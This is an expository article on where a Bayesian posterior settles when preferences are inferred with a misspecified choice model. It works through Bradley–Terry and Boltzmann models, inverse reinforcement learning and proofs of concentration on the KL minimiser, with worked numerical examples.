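# Where a Bayesian posterior settles when preferences are inferred with a wrong model of behaviour

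## Inferring preferences from choices with Bayes' rule

Preference inference means working out what a person, an animal or a machine wants from what it does. Economists estimate shoppers' tastes this way, roboticists estimate the goal behind a demonstration, and AI developers tune language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Nobody observes a preference directly, so every method needs an assumption about how preferences produce choices. The assumption is nearly always too simple, because people forget things, misread labels and act on habit, and no tractable formula captures all of that. An observer who updates beliefs with a wrong formula will still settle on some belief after enough observations, and statisticians can say, under fairly precise conditions, which belief that is.

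### Bayes' rule for a sequence of choices

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the choices that the observer sees, and let θ be a parameter that stands for the chooser's preferences. It may be a single number, such as how much someone likes tea, or a long list of numbers. The observer starts with a prior, P(θ), which gives the probability of each parameter value before any choice comes in. The observer also needs a behavioural model, P(x | θ), which gives the probability of each choice if θ were the truth. Statisticians call the same expression the likelihood when they treat it as a function of θ for a choice already made. If the choices are independent of one another given θ, Bayes' rule multiplies the pieces together:

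P(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · … · P(xₙ | θ) / P(x₁, …, xₙ)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the observer's probability for each θ after seeing the data. The denominator is the same for every θ and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose Anna has either tea or coffee each morning. An observer thinks she is equally likely to be a tea-lover, who has tea on 70 per cent of mornings, or a coffee-lover, who has tea on 30 per cent. Over ten mornings she has tea seven times. Each tea multiplies the odds on "tea-lover" by 0.7/0.3, and each coffee divides them by the same amount, so only the surplus of four teas matters. The odds are now (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which gives a posterior probability of 97 per cent that Anna is a tea-lover. In *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, Liang (2022) analyses the general two-hypothesis case and shows that if one of the hypotheses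 is true, its posterior probability converges to 1.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus one log-likelihood ratio for each choice. The prior stays a single term however many choices are observed, and most of the long-run theory follows from this.

### From rewards to choice probabilities

The 70 per cent above came from nowhere in particular. Behavioural models in actual use derive such numbers from rewards, meaning numerical scores for how much the chooser wants each option. For a choice between two options the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

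P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the chooser takes A 73 per cent of the time. With a gap of 2 this rises to 88 per cent, and with no gap it is 50 per cent. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the formula to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. They also describe its current use in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers fit a reward function to people's pairwise judgements of a language model's answers and then train the model to score well on it.

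With more than two options, and with a dial for how reliably the chooser picks the best one, the formula becomes the Boltzmann-rational model:

P(a) = exp(β · v(a)) / Σ exp(β · v(b)), with the sum over all available options b

Here v(a) is the value of option a and β is the rationality coefficient. Suppose three dishes have values 2, 1 and 0. At β = 1 the diner orders them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At β = 3 the diner orders the best dish about 95 per cent of the time, and at β = 0 the diner picks at random. With two options and β = 1, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The probabilities depend only on the product of β and the values, so doubling every value and halving β does not change them. An observer who does not know β therefore cannot learn the scale of the values from choices alone.

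The formula also keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two options the same whatever else is on offer. A well-known puzzle about buses shows why this can be unrealistic. In it, a traveller drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. If a blue bus is added that differs only in its paint, the formula gives each option a probability of one third, although a real traveller would presumably still drive half the time. Fang and colleagues note that researchers often accept this restriction because it makes the mathematics tractable.

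### Inverse reinforcement learning

Many choices matter because of what they lead to. The standard description of such problems has states (the situations an agent can be in), actions (what it can do in each) and known probabilities of moving from one state to another. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A reward function assigns a number to states or to state–action pairs, and represents what the agent is taken to want. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given the rewards, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from observed actions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early IRL algorithms for the case where the observed behaviour is optimal.

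Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), dropped the requirement of perfect behaviour and put a probability distribution over reward functions. Their likelihood is the Boltzmann-rational formula with the value of an option replaced by Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on, with later rewards discounted. They assume that the agent is pursuing reward and not exploring, and that its policy does not change over time. The second assumption lets them multiply the probabilities of separate state–action pairs. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still treat this likelihood as the standard one.

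For example, a man stands in a hall with two doors. One opens into the kitchen and the other onto a porch, from which a path leads to the garden. The garden is therefore one step further away than the kitchen, and each extra step multiplies a reward by 0.9. The observer considers two reward functions, one in which only the kitchen has value and one in which only the garden does, and the valued place is worth 1 in each. With β set to 2, if the man wants the kitchen, the kitchen and porch doors have Q-values of 1 and 0, and he takes the porch door with probability 1/(1 + e²), about 0.12. If he wants the garden, the Q-values are 0 and 0.9, and the probability is about 0.86. Starting from an even prior, an observer who sees him take the porch door once assigns 88 per cent probability to the garden reward function, and seeing him do so again the next day raises that to 98 per cent.

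A third reward function could make the porch itself worth 0.9 and the garden worth nothing. It gives the same Q-values in the hall as the garden hypothesis, so no number of observed exits from the hall can distinguish the two. Bajgar and colleagues list this as a general feature of IRL, in which several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations. This happens even when the behavioural model is exactly right.

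### When no parameter value is right

A statistical model is a family of distributions, one for each parameter value. In his notebook page *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, Cosma Shalizi calls a model well specified if the family contains the true distribution of the data, and misspecified if it does not. He adds that there are very few situations in which we should expect a model to be well specified. If Anna has tea on 60 per cent of mornings, the observer's two hypotheses, 70 and 30 per cent, form a misspecified model.

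This problem differs from having too little data or a bad prior inside a correct model. After three mornings the observer is unsure about Anna even if one of the hypotheses is true, but more mornings would reduce that uncertainty. More data can also correct a bad prior. Suppose that Anna is a 70 per cent tea-drinker and the observer began by giving that hypothesis one chance in a thousand. Ten mornings with seven teas raise its probability only to 3 per cent, but forty mornings with twenty-eight teas raise it above 99.8 per cent. The exception is a prior that gives the truth zero probability, which Bayes' rule can never raise, so Liang counts such an observer as having a misspecified model. For IRL, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *KD-BIRL* that the posterior from their method, which estimates the likelihood from tasks with known rewards, contracts to the set of reward functions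 equivalent to the true one. Under misspecification there is no true parameter value for the posterior to contract to.

A model of human choice can be wrong simply because people make slips. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, imagine someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective, perhaps because she picked up the wrong pill. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes, but it assumes they become rarer as the loss in reward grows, which may not be true of slips like this one. Suppose she prefers A to B and B to C, and slips on one choice in twenty whatever the stakes. She then takes the better option 95 per cent of the time in every pairing. Under Bradley–Terry, that rate corresponds to a reward gap of 2.94 between A and B, and the same between B and C. The gap between A and C must then be twice as large, which implies that she takes A over C 99.7 per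 cent of the time, so no assignment of rewards gives 95 per cent in all three pairings.

The chooser may also not know what the observer knows. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and an observer who assumes that she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted the walk. Boltzmann-rational agents are noisy only when they choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann agent would need a perfect estimate of what each action is worth, which people do not have. The same problem arises when people rate the answers of language models. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) observes that a vote can split evenly because two answers are equally good, or because one is much better in a way that raters do not notice, and that Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small difference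 in reward.

Finally, the person may have had fewer options than the observer assumes. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she noticed only its flashy wrapping, while a robot assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it. If she saw only one packet, she would have bought it whatever her tastes, so the purchase carries no information about them. Suppose the robot compares two hypotheses, that the flashy packet's reward is 2 higher than the other's or 2 lower. Each purchase then multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by e², about 7.4, and ten purchases take even odds to nearly 500 million to one. The opposite mistake, leaving out an option the person has, is much easier to catch, because if she chooses that option, the robot sees a choice that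 has probability zero under its model. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should then fall back on a safe default.

There is direct evidence that Bradley–Terry does not fit some preference data in use. It describes ten options with nine free numbers, but the preferences among them involve forty-five separate pairwise probabilities, so it rules out most patterns, including cycles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. Xing examined human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two language models, and found a cyclic component larger than sampling noise could explain, which a single score per language model cannot reproduce.

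### Kullback–Leibler divergence

If every parameter value is wrong, it matters how wrong each one is. The measure that Bayes' rule turns out to depend on is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true distribution p and a model distribution q it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x))

which is the expected log-likelihood ratio between the truth and the model, with the expectation taken under the truth. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

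Suppose a model gives a fair coin a 90 per cent chance of heads. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Each toss therefore adds 0.51 on average to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true, fair-coin model. After twenty tosses with ten heads, the likelihood ratio is about 27,000 to 1 in favour of that model.

Exchanging the roles of the two coins changes the divergence, and a 90 per cent coin with a fair-coin model gives 0.37. The order matters because the true process, not the observer's model, determines how often each outcome occurs. An outcome with low probability under the model adds a lot to the divergence if it happens often and almost nothing if it hardly ever happens. The divergence is infinite if the model gives probability zero to something that does occur, whereas giving probability to something that never occurs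 adds only a finite amount.

When a model is misspecified, the posterior concentrates, as observations accumulate, on the parameter value in the prior's support whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the true one. That is, the posterior probability outside any neighbourhood of that value, however small, goes to zero. Statisticians call this value the KL minimiser or the pseudo-true parameter. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a general version of this result for independent observations, under conditions on the prior and on the complexity of the model.

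Anna has tea on 60 per cent of mornings. The divergence from that true rate is 0.023 for the tea-lover hypothesis and 0.192 for the coffee-lover hypothesis. The difference, 0.169, is the average amount each morning adds to the log odds in favour of the tea-lover hypothesis. After a hundred mornings with sixty teas, the odds are about 23 million to one. The observer is then almost certain that Anna has tea on 70 per cent of mornings, which is false, although the tea-lover hypothesis happens to be right about which drink she prefers.

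## Why the posterior concentrates on the KL minimiser

Anna's observer became almost certain of a false hypothesis because each morning added, on average, the same small amount to the log odds. This explanation is nearly complete when there are only two hypotheses. A continuum of parameter values, such as every possible reward difference between tea and coffee, requires a longer argument, because there are infinitely many values to compare and each one may have prior probability zero.

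### The posterior in terms of average log-loss

The log-loss of a parameter value on one choice is −log P(x | θ), where x is the choice that the person actually made. If the behavioural model gave that choice a probability of 0.8, the log-loss is 0.22, and if it gave 0.2, the log-loss is 1.61. The average over n choices is

R_n(θ) = −(1/n) · [log P(x₁ | θ) + … + log P(xₙ | θ)]

and the likelihood of the whole record is exp(−n · R_n(θ)). Let Π(A) be the prior probability of a set A of parameter values, and Π_n(A) its posterior probability after n choices. Bayes' rule then reads

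Π_n(A) = ∫_A exp(−n · R_n(θ)) dΠ(θ) / ∫_Θ exp(−n · R_n(θ)) dΠ(θ)

where Θ is the set of all parameter values. Each integral adds up the likelihood over a set, weighted by the prior. With finitely many parameter values the integrals are ordinary sums.

Suppose that the choices are independent draws from a true distribution p. By the law of large numbers, R_n(θ) approaches its expected value, R(θ) = −Σ p(x) · log P(x | θ). Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) · log p(x) splits this into two parts:

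R(θ) = −Σ p(x) · log p(x) + Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / P(x | θ)) = H(p) + D(p‖P_θ)

Here P_θ is the distribution that the model assigns to θ, and H(p) is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the average log-loss that remains for someone who knows p exactly. H(p) does not depend on θ, so the parameter value with the smallest long-run log-loss is the KL minimiser. KL divergence follows from Bayes' rule as the measure of fit, so nobody has to choose it separately.

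Because the exponent contains the factor n, even a small difference in fit produces a large likelihood ratio as n grows. If one parameter value has an average log-loss 0.01 below another's, the likelihood ratio in its favour is e (about 2.7) after 100 choices and about 22,000 after 1,000.

### Two false hypotheses

Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by 1 and the person chooses exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes, so she picks A with probability 0.73. The observer allows only two values for this probability, 0.6 and 0.8, and considers them equally likely. These correspond to reward differences of 0.41 and 1.39.

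The KL divergence from the truth is about 0.037 for the 0.6 hypothesis and 0.014 for the 0.8 hypothesis. Adding the entropy, 0.583, gives long-run log-losses of 0.620 and 0.597. Each choice therefore adds about 0.023 on average to the log odds in favour of 0.8. For two hypotheses and a true distribution that may differ from both, Liang derives the large-sample approximation

P(0.8 | data) ≈ 1 / (1 + c · exp(−n · (D₀.₆ − D₀.₈)))

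where c is the prior odds of 0.6 against 0.8 and the two D's are the divergences. After 500 choices, of which 365 are A, the odds are about 92,000 to 1 in favour of 0.8. The observer is then practically certain that the reward difference is 1.39, although it is 1.

Those odds are typical, but the odds from an individual record can be quite different. Each A multiplies the odds on 0.8 by 4/3, and each B halves them. The number of A's in 500 choices has a standard deviation of about 10. The 0.6 hypothesis is ahead when there are 353 A's or fewer, which happens in about 12 per cent of records. With 5,000 choices, the 0.6 hypothesis is ahead in only about one record in ten thousand.

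If the person picks A with probability 0.70, exactly midway between the two hypotheses, the posterior still converges to 0.6, because the divergence is 0.0216 for 0.6 and 0.0282 for 0.8. Both hypotheses are wrong by ten percentage points, but log-loss depends on ratios of probabilities, so giving B a probability of 0.2 when the truth is 0.3 produces a larger expected log-loss than giving it 0.4. B is rarer than A, but each B is stronger evidence. On average, each choice adds 0.7 × 0.288 = 0.201 to the log odds in favour of 0.8 through the A's and subtracts 0.3 × 0.693 = 0.208 through the B's. The break-even point is a true probability of about 0.707. Because the truth is so close to it, convergence is slow, and after 500 choices the 0.8 hypothesis is still ahead in about 37 per cent of records.

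The same reasoning covers any finite list of hypotheses. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the conditions as a finite KL divergence for every parameter value, a single value with the smallest divergence, and positive prior probability for each value. The average log-losses of finitely many hypotheses all converge, so eventually the hypothesis with the lowest R_n is also the one with the lowest R.

### Conditions for a continuum of parameter values

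Behavioural models usually have continuous parameters, so the argument needs further conditions. The following is one convenient set for choices drawn independently from a fixed distribution p.

- The parameter space Θ is compact. For a parameter that is a list of numbers, this means closed and bounded. Rewards between −10 and 10, end points included, form a compact space, whereas unrestricted rewards do not.
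- The long-run log-loss R(θ) is finite and continuous in θ.
- R_n converges to R uniformly, so that the largest gap between R_n(θ) and R(θ) over all θ goes to zero. The ordinary law of large numbers gives convergence only at each θ separately, and the posterior can go astray when uniformity fails.
- One parameter value, θ*, has a smaller R than every other. If several values tie, the posterior still concentrates on the set of them, but how it divides its probability among them is a separate problem.
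- The prior gives positive probability to every ball around θ*, however small.

None of these conditions requires p to be in the model. If p is in the model and θ* is the true parameter value, the theorem becomes the familiar result that a Bayesian observer learns the truth. If one choice in the record affects the next, a different law of large numbers is needed.

### The proof

Let A be the set of parameter values outside an arbitrary neighbourhood of θ*, for example all those at least a distance ε from θ*. We want to show that Π_n(A) goes to zero. If A is empty, Π_n(A) is already zero.

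Because A is closed and bounded and R is continuous, R has a smallest value on A at some actual point of A. That point is not θ*, and θ* is the only minimiser, so R is strictly larger there. Call the difference η:

η = min over A of R(θ) − R(θ*) > 0

Every parameter value outside the neighbourhood therefore has a long-run log-loss at least η above the minimum. Without compactness this could fail, because R might approach its minimum again as the parameter values become more remote, and the gap would then be zero.

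By uniform convergence, R_n(θ) is within η/4 of R(θ) for all θ together once n is large enough. For every θ in A this gives R_n(θ) ≥ R(θ*) + η − η/4 = R(θ*) + 3η/4. The prior probability of A is at most one, so the numerator of the posterior satisfies

∫_A exp(−n · R_n(θ)) dΠ(θ) ≤ exp(−n · (R(θ*) + 3η/4))

The denominator needs a lower bound. The point θ* cannot supply one alone, because in a continuum its own prior probability is usually zero. By continuity, however, there is a small ball B around θ* in which R(θ) ≤ R(θ*) + η/4. Inside it, R_n(θ) ≤ R(θ*) + η/2, since the sampling error adds at most another η/4. The whole integral is at least as large as the part over B, so

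∫_Θ exp(−n · R_n(θ)) dΠ(θ) ≥ Π(B) · exp(−n · (R(θ*) + η/2))

Dividing the upper bound by the lower one gives

Π_n(A) ≤ exp(−n · η/4) / Π(B)

The ball B does not change as n grows, and the prior gives it positive probability, so the right-hand side goes to zero. Since ε was arbitrary, this proves that the posterior concentrates on the KL minimiser.

The term R(θ*) has cancelled, so the bound depends only on how much worse the other parameter values fit than θ*, however badly θ* itself fits. An observer with a terrible model can therefore become just as certain as one with a nearly perfect model.

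The bound also shows how the prior affects convergence. If η is 0.02 and Π(B) is one in a thousand, the bound falls below 1 per cent after about 2,300 choices. If Π(B) is one in a million, it takes about 3,700. Making Π(B) a thousand times smaller therefore adds about 1,400 choices but does not change where the posterior settles. These figures apply only once R_n is within η/4 of R everywhere, and how soon that happens depends on the model.

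Margins other than a quarter also work. In *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World*, Thomas, Denault and colleagues (2026) prove a more general theorem by the same steps with margins of an eighth, and obtain exp(−5nη/8) in place of exp(−nη/4). They assume a positive gap instead of deriving it from compactness. Their uniform convergence and their conclusion both hold with probability approaching one. If uniform convergence holds with probability one, the argument above gives concentration with probability one.

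Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews another description of the posterior that makes the roles of the two integrals easier to see. Among all probability distributions q over the parameters, the posterior is the one that minimises

n · E_q[R_n(θ)] + D(q‖Π)

where E_q is the average over q. The first term measures misfit to the data and grows with n, while the second measures departure from the prior. An observer who restricts the prior to the small ball B pays log(1/Π(B)) in the second term, which is about 6.9 if Π(B) is one in a thousand, and pays it only once. Belief outside the neighbourhood costs roughly an extra η for every choice.

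The lower bound on the denominator used only the fact that parameters in B fit almost as well as θ*. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2015), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, therefore state the prior condition in terms of fit. For any margin above the minimum divergence from the truth, the prior must give positive probability to the set of distributions within that margin. They construct examples where the model is a whole space of distributions and this condition is not enough for concentration. Under compactness and a further condition that ties closeness of fit to closeness of distributions, they cover the region far from the minimiser with a finite number of small balls. They show that the posterior probability of each ball goes to zero, so the posterior probability of the whole region does too.

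### Berk's theorem and its successors

The result goes back to Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Berk showed that under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a set he called the asymptotic carrier, which depends on the model, the actual distribution of the observations and the parameter values the prior allows. The set may contain more than one point, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles on any fixed distribution over it. Economists now use the theorem to study people and firms that learn with wrong models of their surroundings. For example, in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, Jin (2026) starts from the theorem to study the case where many parameter values fit equally well.

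Four years later, Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, again without assuming a correct model. Berk found that exponential models behave well under mild assumptions. In these models, the log-probability is linear in the parameter apart from a normalising term. The choice probabilities of the Bradley–Terry and Boltzmann-rational models have this form when values are linear in the parameters. Berk left open the case of the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, when both its centre and its spread are unknown.

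Bunke and Milhaud (1998), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes Estimates Under Possibly Incorrect Models*, settled that case for a broad class of true distributions and proved a stronger result. Concentration in Berk's sense still allows the posterior to place a small probability very far from the minimiser. If it places probability 1/n at a distance of n², that probability goes to zero but contributes n to the average distance, so the posterior mean could diverge. Bunke and Milhaud proved that the average distance also goes to zero, as does the average of any positive power of it. When the KL minimiser is unique, the posterior mean therefore converges to it, which matters to anyone who reports or acts on a single estimate.

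Bunke and Milhaud allow the parameter space to be unbounded. Instead of compactness, they require the overlap between the model distribution and the true one to shrink at a minimum rate as the parameter moves away, so that distant values cannot fit well. They also require every parameter value to give positive density to the same outcomes. They describe their conditions as somewhat stronger than Berk's but more explicit.

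### Learning reward weights from pairwise choices

A recent application adapts language models to individual users. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a library of models that share a common base, each trained to score well on one reward, such as the coherence of a story or the vividness of its imagery. A weighted average of the models' parameters gives a new model that trades off these rewards. Users can rarely state the weights they want, so the method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging, infers them from users' choices between pairs of outputs and averages the models using the posterior mean.

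The behavioural model is a version of Bradley–Terry. Let d be the list of differences between the reward scores of outputs A and B, scaled so that the largest difference has size one. Let w be the user's weights, which are non-negative and add up to one, and let τ be a positive temperature, the inverse of a rationality coefficient. The model is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·d / τ))

where w·d is the weighted sum of the differences. The scaling keeps the direction of the differences but discards their overall size. A user who chooses more reliably when two outputs differ a lot will therefore generally not fit the model exactly. Other users may care about something that no reward in the library measures. One of the simulated readers in the study prefers stories that treat wrongdoing through repair and not punishment, and none of the sixteen story rewards scores that. For such a reader there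 are no true weights to recover, and the posterior can only move towards the mixture of available rewards that best predicts the choices.

Shen and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates without assuming that the behavioural model is correct. They assume independent comparisons from one fixed distribution, a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood in the parameter space, and score differences that vary in every direction. The last condition is needed because, if coherence and vividness always rose and fell together in the outputs shown, the user's choices could not determine their separate weights. They also assume that the expected log-loss has a minimum at some admissible w and a finite, positive τ. This excludes a user who chooses at random, because the best-fitting temperature would be infinite, and a user who always follows some weighting, because lowering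 the temperature would always improve the fit.

Uniqueness follows from the shape of the log-loss. Shen and colleagues replace w and τ by the single list b = w/τ, from which both can be recovered because the weights add up to one. Let s be the probability that the model gives to A. The log-loss of a choice, as a function of b, then has the matrix of second derivatives

s · (1 − s) · d dᵀ

where d dᵀ is the table of all products of pairs of entries of d. The log-loss thus curves upwards when b moves along d and is flat only in directions at right angles to d. Averaged over comparisons that vary in every direction, it curves upwards everywhere, which is what strict convexity means here. Two separate minima are then impossible, since the point halfway between them would have a lower log-loss than either.

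Convexity also makes compactness unnecessary. The parameter space is unbounded because τ can be arbitrarily close to zero, but Shen and colleagues establish the gap η only on the surface of a ball around the minimiser, and need uniform convergence only inside that ball. If a convex function rises by some amount from the centre to the surface, it rises by at least as much again over each further stretch of the same length in the same direction, so the gap is at least as large at every point outside the ball. The rest of the proof is the same as before and ends with exp(−3nη/8) divided by the prior probability of a small ball.

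The expected log-loss is an average over the comparisons that the user sees, so the limit depends on which questions the observer asks. The person in the earlier example prefers A to B and B to C, and chooses wrongly one time in twenty whatever the stakes. If the observer asks about all three pairings equally often, the posterior concentrates on a reward gap of 2.31 between A and B, and the same between B and C. The fitted probability of choosing the preferred option is then 91 per cent for A over B and for B over C, and 99 per cent for A over C, while the true probability is 95 per cent for all three. The fitted model still gets A's overall share of wins right, because 91 and 99 average to 95.

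If only 10 per cent of the questions are about A and B, and 45 per cent are about each of the other pairings, the limits become 1.47 and 2.44. The observer concludes that the step from C to B matters much more to her than the step from B to A, although she treats the pairings identically. Frequent questions count for more in the average, so most of the misfit falls on the rare pairing. Thomas and colleagues show that the limit moves to the one for a target population if the likelihood of each observation is raised to a power equal to its frequency in that population divided by its frequency in the data. In this example, a weight of 3.33 on the rare pairing and 0.74 on the others would bring both gaps back to 2.31.

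Shen and colleagues ran experiments on radiology report summaries, image captions and short stories, with libraries of 29, 21 and 16 models respectively. A larger language model simulated most of the users, choosing between outputs according to a written description of a reader. With 100 choices per simulated user, the simulated users preferred the personalised model to an equal-weight average in 92 per cent of decided comparisons for summaries, 77 per cent for captions and 64 per cent for stories. In six pairs of contrasting users, each user preferred the model fitted to their own choices. The same pattern appeared when one of the researchers acted as a human user under two sets of instructions.

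These results show that the inferred weights are useful, but they do not test the limit theorem. Judges often preferred the outputs of a maximum-likelihood estimate, which minimises R_n without a prior. For summaries, the Bayesian method won only 28 per cent of decided comparisons against this estimate with 100 choices, and 44 per cent with 500. The gap should narrow somewhat as choices accumulate, because both estimates approach the same KL minimiser and the prior matters less. For captions, though, the Bayesian method's share rose only from 44.7 to 45.4 per cent.

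The study also checked the posterior's uncertainty on simulated choices. After 10 comparisons, its nominal 90 per cent intervals contained the true values 88.9 per cent of the time, but intervals based on the prior alone did about equally well. The simulation also drew the choices from the assumed behavioural model, so it did not test the intervals under misspecification.

The simulated users also did not supply the independent comparisons that the proof assumes. For each task, the researchers built a pool from 250 inputs with four pairs of outputs each, so different comparisons could share an input or an output. They kept only the comparisons in which the simulated user chose the same output in both presentation orders. This presumably removed many close calls. If so, the posterior was tracking a more decisive user than the one described in the instructions.

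## What uniform convergence rules out

The proof that the posterior concentrates on the KL minimiser requires a sample size n at which the average log-loss R_n(θ) is close to its long-run value R(θ) for every θ at once. The ordinary law of large numbers guarantees only that each θ has a sample size after which its own gap stays small. This sample size can differ from one θ to the next, and there may be no n large enough for all of them. The posterior is computed from the same n choices for every θ, so a value whose log-loss is still far below its long-run level can receive most of the probability. With more choices, that value's log-loss will approach its long-run level, but by then another value may have a log-loss far below its own long-run level and receive most of the probability instead.

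### Convergence at one parameter value and at all of them

In the Bradley–Terry model with one unknown reward difference, d, R_n(d) differs from R(d) by exactly |d| · |e|, where e is the difference between the observed share of B choices and the true probability of choosing B. If the person picks A with probability 0.73, |e| is typically about 0.014 after 1,000 choices, so the gap is about 0.014 at d = 1, 0.07 at d = 5 and 14 at d = 1,000. The gap at any fixed d goes to zero as n grows, but the largest gap over all real numbers is infinite at every n unless e happens to be zero. If d is restricted to the range from −5 to 5, the largest gap is 5|e|, which does go to zero.

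Uniform convergence fails over the unbounded range, but this does not prevent concentration here. The long-run log-loss at d = 1,000 is about 270, so an error of 14 is too small to make that value competitive with θ*, and the convexity argument of Shen and colleagues covers the whole range. Uniform convergence is therefore sufficient for concentration but not necessary. The parameter values that could prevent concentration are those that fit the record better than θ* but fit worse in the long run.

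A uniform law of large numbers gives general conditions under which the largest gap goes to zero. The parameter space must be compact, the log-loss of each possible choice must be continuous in θ, and some function of the choice alone, with a finite expected value, must bound the size of the log-loss at every θ. The argument covers the parameter space with a finite net of balls:

1. Around any θ, take a small ball and note, for each possible choice, the highest and the lowest log-loss inside it. As the ball shrinks, both approach the log-loss at θ, by continuity. Because of the bound, their expected values approach R(θ) too. Each θ therefore has a ball in which the two expected values differ by less than δ.
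2. By compactness, finitely many of these balls cover the whole space. Call their number K.
3. The ordinary law of large numbers applies to the 2K averages of highest and lowest log-losses. Since there are finitely many, all of them are within δ of their expected values once n is large enough.

For every θ in a ball, this gives

R_n(θ) ≤ average highest ≤ expected highest + δ ≤ expected lowest + 2δ ≤ R(θ) + 2δ

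and the same steps in the other direction give R_n(θ) ≥ R(θ) − 2δ. Since δ was arbitrary, convergence is uniform.

If the log-losses are bounded, the chance that a given average is off by more than δ falls exponentially with n, so the sample size needed to keep all K balls' averages within δ with high probability grows in proportion to log K. Dividing the range of each of nine rewards into 100 parts gives 10¹⁸ balls, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 41. More data may not be enough when the number of relevant hypotheses grows exponentially with n, because log K then grows in proportion to n.

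### Hypotheses that repeat the record

*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives an extreme example. For any record, there is a hypothesis that the source will repeat that record forever. It gives the data seen so far a probability of one, which no hypothesis that allows for other records can match. New data will almost certainly contradict it soon, but a hypothesis that the source repeats the longer record will then fit perfectly.

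Suppose an observer gives probability one half to the hypothesis that Anna has tea each morning with probability 80 per cent, independently of other mornings. The other half goes to hypotheses on which she repeats a fixed pattern of teas and coffees. The 2ᵏ patterns of length k share a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of this half equally. Anna in fact has tea on 60 per cent of mornings, including 120 of the first 200.

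The 80 per cent hypothesis gives this record a probability of exp(−155.5). The hypothesis that repeats exactly these 200 mornings had a tiny prior probability, but it is now more than 500 times as probable as the 80 per cent hypothesis. Longer patterns that begin with the same 200 mornings fit equally well, and all the patterns that still fit are together about 110,000 times as probable as the 80 per cent hypothesis. The next morning will eliminate about half of them, reducing the group's log-likelihood by 0.69. The 80 per cent hypothesis's log-likelihood falls by an average of 0.78 per morning, so the group's relative probability keeps growing. Every pattern has an infinite KL divergence from the truth, because it gives probability zero to things Anna will do. The 80 per cent hypothesis minimises the KL divergence, yet its posterior probability goes to zero.

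If the observer had the true 60 per cent hypothesis instead of the 80 per cent one, that hypothesis would be ahead of the patterns by about 11,000 to 1. For a true distribution p and any other distribution q, the expected value of q(x)/p(x) under p is at most one, even if q is an average over a huge family. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the ratio exceeds K is then at most 1/K. This bound can fail when the denominator is a wrong hypothesis, even the best one available. With the 80 per cent hypothesis in the denominator and a fair coin in the numerator, the expected ratio for one morning is 0.6 · 0.5/0.8 + 0.4 · 0.5/0.2 = 1.375, and it grows by that factor with each further morning.

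Egorov's theorem does not solve this problem. It guarantees that convergence at each parameter value is uniform outside some set of arbitrarily small prior probability, but the surviving patterns also had a very small prior probability, below 2⁻²⁰⁰. Shalizi therefore requires the prior probability of the excluded set to shrink exponentially as the record grows. The remaining hypotheses must also include some whose fit approaches the best available. This condition could fail if the best hypotheses were also the slowest to converge.

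### Kleijn and van der Vaart's conditions for large models

Many useful models, such as the set of all smooth functions from a product's features to its reward, are too large for a fixed finite net. Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 theorem replaces the net with a limit on how fast the model's effective size may grow. Let p be the true distribution, q* the member of the model with the smallest KL divergence from p, and εₙ a sequence of distances that goes to zero slowly enough that nεₙ² goes to infinity. The theorem has two main conditions.

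The first condition is that the prior must give probability at least exp(−Lnεₙ²), for some constant L, to the set of distributions whose divergence is within εₙ² of the minimum and whose log-likelihood ratio to q* has a mean square of at most εₙ². This keeps the denominator of the posterior from being too small, as the small ball around θ* did in the compact case.

The second condition, on entropy, controls the numerator. Kleijn and van der Vaart divide the distributions at distances between ε and 2ε from q* into convex pieces, where a convex set is one that contains every mixture of its members. The number of pieces must be at most exp(nεₙ²) for every ε above εₙ. Each member q of a piece must also satisfy, for some power α between zero and one,

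E_p[(q/q*)^α] ≤ exp(−ε²/4)

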